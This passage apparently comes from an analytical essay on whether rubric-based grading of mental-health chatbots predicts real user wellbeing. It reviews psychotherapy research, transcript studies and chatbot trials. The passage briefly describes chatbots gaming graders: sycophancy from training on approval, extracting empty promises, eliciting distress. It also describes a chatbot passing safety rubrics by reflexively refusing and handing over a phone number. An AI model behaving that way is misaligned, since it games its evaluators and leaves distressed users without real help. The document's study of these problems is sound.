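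The content of the questionnaires is a worse obstacle. Patients fill in most of them, and a typical item is "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare." A flattering chatbot could score highly on that item. The correlation of 0.278 comes from therapists who had not been adjusted over thousands of rounds to make patients agree with that statement, so the correlation may not hold for a chatbot that had been. Training a chatbot on these scores would be hard to distinguish from training it on user approval, which OpenAI believes helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic.

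Researchers who study human therapists already use the therapeutic alliance as a surrogate for patient outcomes. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, a pilot trial of a training course for therapists, measured whether patients rated the alliance more highly after the training, because measuring symptoms would have required following patients over time. Its authors call this choice a major limitation.

### Why the correlations may be so low

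One explanation is that the therapists differed too little in competence. Power and colleagues point out that many of the data come from clinical trials, which train, supervise and monitor therapists so that they all deliver the treatment in much the same way. A correlation shrinks when one of the two measures hardly varies. If competence and outcome correlated at 0.30 among all therapists, and competence varied only a quarter as much among those in a trial, the correlation in the trial would be about 0.08, close to the 0.07 in the earlier review.

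Chatbots vary far more in skill than supervised therapists do. The small model in *TherapyGym* showed almost no therapy skills before training and a fair number afterwards, which is probably a much bigger change than the gap between two such therapists. The psychotherapy results therefore don't rule out a benefit from teaching basic skills to a chatbot that has none, but they give less support to raising a score that is already good.

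Noisy ratings also lower the correlations. In the studies that Power and colleagues reviewed, raters scored an average of only 32% of a patient's sessions. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* explains that the patient and the session affect how a therapist behaves, so researchers need several sessions to rate competence reliably.

That influence can do more than add noise. *Responsiveness in psychotherapy* (1998) tries to explain why research often fails to confirm the importance of things that seem obviously important to practitioners. It attributes this to therapists adjusting what they do to each patient's needs. Suppose that asking detailed questions about risk always adds 2 points to a patient's improvement. Half the patients are severely ill and half are mildly ill, and therapists sensibly question 80% of the severe group in detail but only 20% of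 the mild group.

| Average improvement | Few questions about risk | Detailed questions about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 2 | 4 |
| Mildly ill patients | 8 | 10 |
| All patients, as therapists treat them | 6.8 | 5.2 |

The questions help everybody, but the patients who got them improved less on average because most of them were severely ill. A chatbot's logs would show the same pattern, since replies full of crisis questions go to the users in the worst condition. A developer who compared rubric scores with later wellbeing could wrongly conclude that the crisis criteria do harm.

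Researchers can avoid this by having actors play standard patients, which *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* describes as a recommended way to rate competence. Simulated users serve the same purpose for chatbots by presenting every model with the same cases. Both methods make scores comparable, but neither includes a real patient whose improvement could be measured.

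A fixed list of techniques may also reward the wrong thing if good therapists adapt to each client. *Treatment adherence*, a study of psychodynamic therapists, found that those who varied their techniques more from client to client tended to have better outcomes across their caseload. Rubrics written for individual conversations can allow for this variation. A single shared rubric saves far more clinician time, but it can allow for the variation only if it includes rules for when each criterion applies.

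Early improvement has the opposite effect and makes ratings look more useful than they are. A patient who already feels better by the third week is easier to work with, so the therapist looks more skilful and the alliance seems stronger. *Does Practice Make Perfect?* cites a meta-analysis in which alliance and symptom reduction each predicted the other, at least early in treatment. The review by Power and colleagues may be especially prone to this problem because, where a study had rated sessions at several points, they used the rating closest to the end of therapy, by which time much of the improvement had probably happened. Some of the 0.17 for competence may therefore come from recovery raising the ratings.

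### Transcripts labelled by machine

The closest precedent for automated grading is a study of online cognitive behavioural therapy, *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning* (Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a model to label the content of session transcripts, measured how much of each kind of therapy a patient had received, and examined whether those amounts were associated with the patient's improvement. Several of the researchers worked for Ieso Digital Health, which provides such therapy.

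*Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, a review of the field, reports that patients whose sessions spent more time on cognitive and behavioural techniques had higher odds of improving and staying engaged. The American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* adds that patients whose sessions contained more talk unrelated to therapy were less likely to improve. This is the best evidence that automated analysis of a transcript can provide information about recovery, because the outcome was a change in the patients rather than another opinion about the text.

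The finding is less encouraging as a guide to training. The model measured how much of a technique the sessions contained, not how well the therapist used it, so it is closer to a measure of adherence than of competence. In a large set of transcripts, even a very weak association can be statistically significant, so the finding is compatible with the tiny adherence correlations in the two reviews. The therapists also chose what to talk about. A patient whose marriage is collapsing talks about that in the session, which leaves less time for the planned exercise, and that patient would probably have recovered more slowly anyway. Making the therapist stick to the exercise might help such a patient or drive them away.

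A follow-up by the same group found that patients who expressed a desire or commitment to change were more likely to improve. If a grader gave credit whenever a user made such a statement, a chatbot could learn to extract promises ("Will you tell me that you'll try?") from people whose motivation hadn't changed. The statements would then no longer predict improvement.

*Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* compared several outcomes for the same clients. Therapists' interventions and session topics together correlated at 0.46 with clients' satisfaction and 0.43 with their engagement, but only 0.13 with the change in their scores on the PHQ-8 depression questionnaire. Squared, these correlations mean that the content explains 21% of the variation in satisfaction and under 2% of the variation in symptom change. A correlation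 of this type can't be negative and tends to rise as researchers add predictors, so even 0.13 may be an overestimate. The gap is partly because changes in symptoms are harder to measure than satisfaction. Still, a developer who validated a grader against users' satisfaction would get a reassuring result while learning little about whether users' depression improved.

The counselling study linked better outcomes to more supportive counselling, whereas Ewbank and colleagues linked them to cognitive and behavioural techniques. Both findings may be right, since the studies differed in clients, services and methods, but a rubric based on one would favour a different kind of reply from a rubric based on the other.

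Some transcript studies use "outcome" to mean something that happens within the conversation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used GPT-4o-mini to score 1,573 therapy sessions with 37 clients. Its scores agreed well with those of human annotators (ICCs of 0.60 to 0.81). When therapists showed more empathy, clients' next remarks disclosed slightly more and expressed slightly more sadness and anxiety (coefficients of about 0.09 to 0.12), and slightly less enjoyment. Chen and colleagues call these "client outcomes", though they reflect only what clients said moments later. Earlier work does link emotional expression in sessions to later change, but a chatbot rewarded for these outcomes would learn to get people to express distress, whether or not that relieved it.

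Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016) had done similar work a decade earlier in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, looking for conversation strategies associated with better results in counselling by text message. They also measured the outcomes of conversations. That is reasonable for a crisis service, where helping someone get through the night matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how people fared in the following weeks.

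### Chatbot trials that measured people

The chatbot studies below assessed conversations, people, or in a few cases both. Based on the published studies or others' descriptions of them, none compares an expert's or a grader's score for a conversation with later changes in the health of the person who had it. These studies therefore neither directly support nor directly refute the central assumption behind training on rubrics, that highly rated conversations leave people better off.

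VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) describes Dartmouth College's Therabot as the first generative AI mental health chatbot with clinical results in a published trial. According to *The Therabot study*, by the software vendor Upheal, 210 adults with clinically significant symptoms either used Therabot for four weeks, for an average of six hours in total, or received no treatment. *TherapyGym* cites the trial as evidence that therapy chatbots can reduce depression and anxiety. Because the trial compared Therabot as a whole with no treatment, it can't show which conversations helped.

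Such a trial produces what a test of rubrics needs: transcripts and later symptom scores for the same people. With about 105 chatbot users, an analysis relating the two would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a link as strong as the alliance's. Detecting a link as weak as the 0.07 for therapists' competence with the same probability would take about 1,600 users. A null result from a trial of Therabot's size would therefore rule out only a fairly strong relationship.

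*AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026), a Swedish study, comes closest to pairing an expert's verdict on each message with real outcomes. Its 263 adult participants took a nine-week online course with feedback, took the same course without feedback, or went on a waiting list. The feedback came about once a week from either a human therapist or an OpenAI model. A licensed psychologist reviewed every message from the model before it was sent and approved all of them unchanged.

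People who took the course improved much more than those who waited. Symptoms did not differ significantly between human and AI feedback, but the trial stopped early and couldn't show that AI feedback was as good. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −3.62 to 5.91 points on a 68-point scale, extending beyond the 3.32 points the researchers had set as the largest acceptable difference. Because the psychologist passed every message, the ratings couldn't predict who would improve. The same problem would arise with a well-trained chatbot that nearly always satisfies its rubric.

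Participants' ratings of the alliance did vary, and stronger ratings predicted a later fall in symptoms, while symptoms didn't predict later alliance ratings. This counts against the idea that early improvement fully explains the link. But the data couldn't support the more demanding analysis of changes within each person, so the link may exist only because people who trust helpers easily also tend to recover. The ratings also came from the participants rather than from outside readers of the messages.

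Chatbots' advice changes what people do, so its quality matters. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites Luettgau and colleagues' study from the UK AI Security Institute's trial of personal advice, in which people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Following the advice does not mean they benefited from it. *Tailored to you* also cites an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice that came with bad justifications. If that holds for personal advice, a rubric that rewards clear explanations will make advice more influential whether or not it is right.

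A 2026 study of 65 Danish university students has the opposite gap, since it includes careful ratings of the conversations but does not report any change in the students. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes how each student, mildly or moderately distressed, spent 30 minutes with a chatbot that delivered cognitive behavioural therapy. Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. The chatbot reached the usual threshold for competence, 40 points out of 66, in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, against 40.3 for human practitioners in 18 earlier studies, and the difference disappeared when the researchers kept only the six best of those studies.

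The chatbot scored higher than human therapists on general skills such as empathy, and lower on technical ones such as identifying a person's key beliefs and guiding them towards new insights. The correlation between total score and outcome in human therapists may therefore not apply to a chatbot whose total comes from a different mix of skills. Arthur Herbener, who led the study, told Dolan that "good observable skill in delivering therapy is not the same as clinical effectiveness." He also suggested that chatbots may need new scales that account for their tendency to affirm people too readily.

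Two further studies combine a measure of the conversation with reports from the people in it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) was open to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App, where a plain chatbot or one of two structured versions helped them prepare for a medical appointment. Independent clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient. Participants who had these conversations also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

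This design suits testing a surrogate because people didn't choose their own chatbot. The clinicians' ratings and the users' reports moved in the same direction, but the study compared groups, so it doesn't show that people within a group felt better prepared when their conversations were rated higher. Participants also answered straight after the chat and before the appointment, so the agreement is between two early judgements and doesn't show whether the ratings predict health outcomes.

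In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), participants either had three five-minute conversations with a chatbot on emotional topics or wrote a journal entry on the same topics, then rated how happy they felt. The conversations raised happiness more than journaling did, and the researchers looked for features of the exchange that explained the effect. The study has both conversation text and outcomes for the same people, but the outcome is momentary mood, which flattery would be expected to improve.

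### What happens after the last message

A transcript ends when the user closes the app, so it usually doesn't show what the person did next. A reply that names a crisis line and explains what to expect from the call may earn full marks, but the person may then call, put it off, get no answer, or have such a bad call that they never try again. Users occasionally come back and say what happened, but they are unlikely to be typical, since the people whom a referral helped most may have no reason to return.

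Someone who stops writing to a chatbot may have recovered, found a therapist, moved to another chatbot or become much worse. A developer who counted returning users as successes would give no credit when someone left because they had recovered or found a therapist. Counting departures as successes would also be wrong, because it would include people who left after becoming much worse.

Dependence can build up over months of conversations that are each acceptable. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening might get warm, sensible replies that all encourage him to see his friends, so every reply would pass a criterion against replacing people. If he then stops seeing his friends because the chatbot is easier company, the harm comes from his pattern of use rather than from any single reply. A grader that read all the conversations together might detect that he mentions his friends less,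 but it couldn't determine whether the chatbot had caused this or whether he had turned to the chatbot because his friends had moved away.

The amount of use is also ambiguous. Six hours in four weeks looks like good engagement with treatment in the Therabot trial, but with a companion app it might be a sign of reliance. The transcripts could look similar in both cases.

People also tend to seek help when they feel worst, so many will feel better a week later whatever reply they received. A developer who surveyed users after difficult conversations without a comparison group would find improvement and could easily credit the rubric for it.

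### Rubrics as a floor against harm

The best defense of these rubrics is that they can be worth having even if they don't predict benefit. A hospital doesn't need to show that avoiding wrong medicines correlates with recovery before it forbids them. Similarly, if a chatbot tells a suicidal person which method to use, the reply is bad whether or not that person survives. On this view, a rubric sets a minimum standard, and Belli and colleagues claim no more than that for VERA-MH.

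Rare harms hardly affect a correlation even when they are serious, so the low correlations in psychotherapy are not an argument against such a floor. Suppose that one conversation in 200 contains a plainly harmful reply, and that the people who receive it end up a full standard deviation worse off than others, which is a large effect. The correlation between avoiding such replies and doing well would be only about 0.07, the same as the average that Webb and colleagues found for competence and could not distinguish from zero. Yet if one in 200 of the more than a million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week received such a reply, that would be several thousand people a week.

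There is a little direct evidence that poor practice matters more than small differences between adequate therapists. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* cites a study by Branson and colleagues that found no steady relationship between therapists' competence and their patients' results, although the least competent 10% of therapists had the worst results and the most competent 10% had better ones. This supports setting a minimum standard of competence, but it doesn't suggest that skill above the minimum makes no difference.

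Outcome studies are unlikely to settle whether the floor works, because they leave out the people who need it most. The Swedish trial excluded anyone with a significant risk of suicide or very severe depression, and the Danish study excluded students in severe distress. No ethics committee would let researchers randomly assign suicidal people to a chatbot that fails the rubric, so the case for the floor has to rest on clinical reasoning and reviews of conversations that ended badly.

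Only some criteria belong in a rubric meant as a floor, or minimum standard. "Does not describe a method of suicide" belongs because it concerns a harm that the reply itself would do. "Names a crisis line" protects the user only if they call and the call helps, so it is a surrogate for the user's outcome. Clinicians disagree about whether a reply should avoid questioning a delusion. When developers defend a whole rubric as a floor, they often apply that argument to many criteria of the second and third kinds, though it fits only the first.

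Training a chatbot to meet a minimum standard should also have different effects from training it to maximize a total score. A minimum standard gives no extra credit for exceeding it, so it stops influencing training once every response in a group passes, as it should. A total that adds points for each element present keeps rewarding additions even after the reply is safe. A hard constraint like the one in *CARE* keeps the minimum standard separate from the total, but the developer would still need another reward to make the chatbot helpful. Violations rose in *TherapyGym* without the safety penalty, which suggests that the constraint would have to stay in place alongside that reward.

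The floor also depends on the grader detecting the harm, and even the best graders in the VERA-MH validation missed about one in seven of the ratings that clinicians considered most serious. A chatbot can also satisfy any list of prohibitions by doing very little. It would pass if it responded to every mention of sadness with a phone number and a polite refusal to continue, and its transcripts would not show whether the user then looked for advice in a forum that encourages self-harm.
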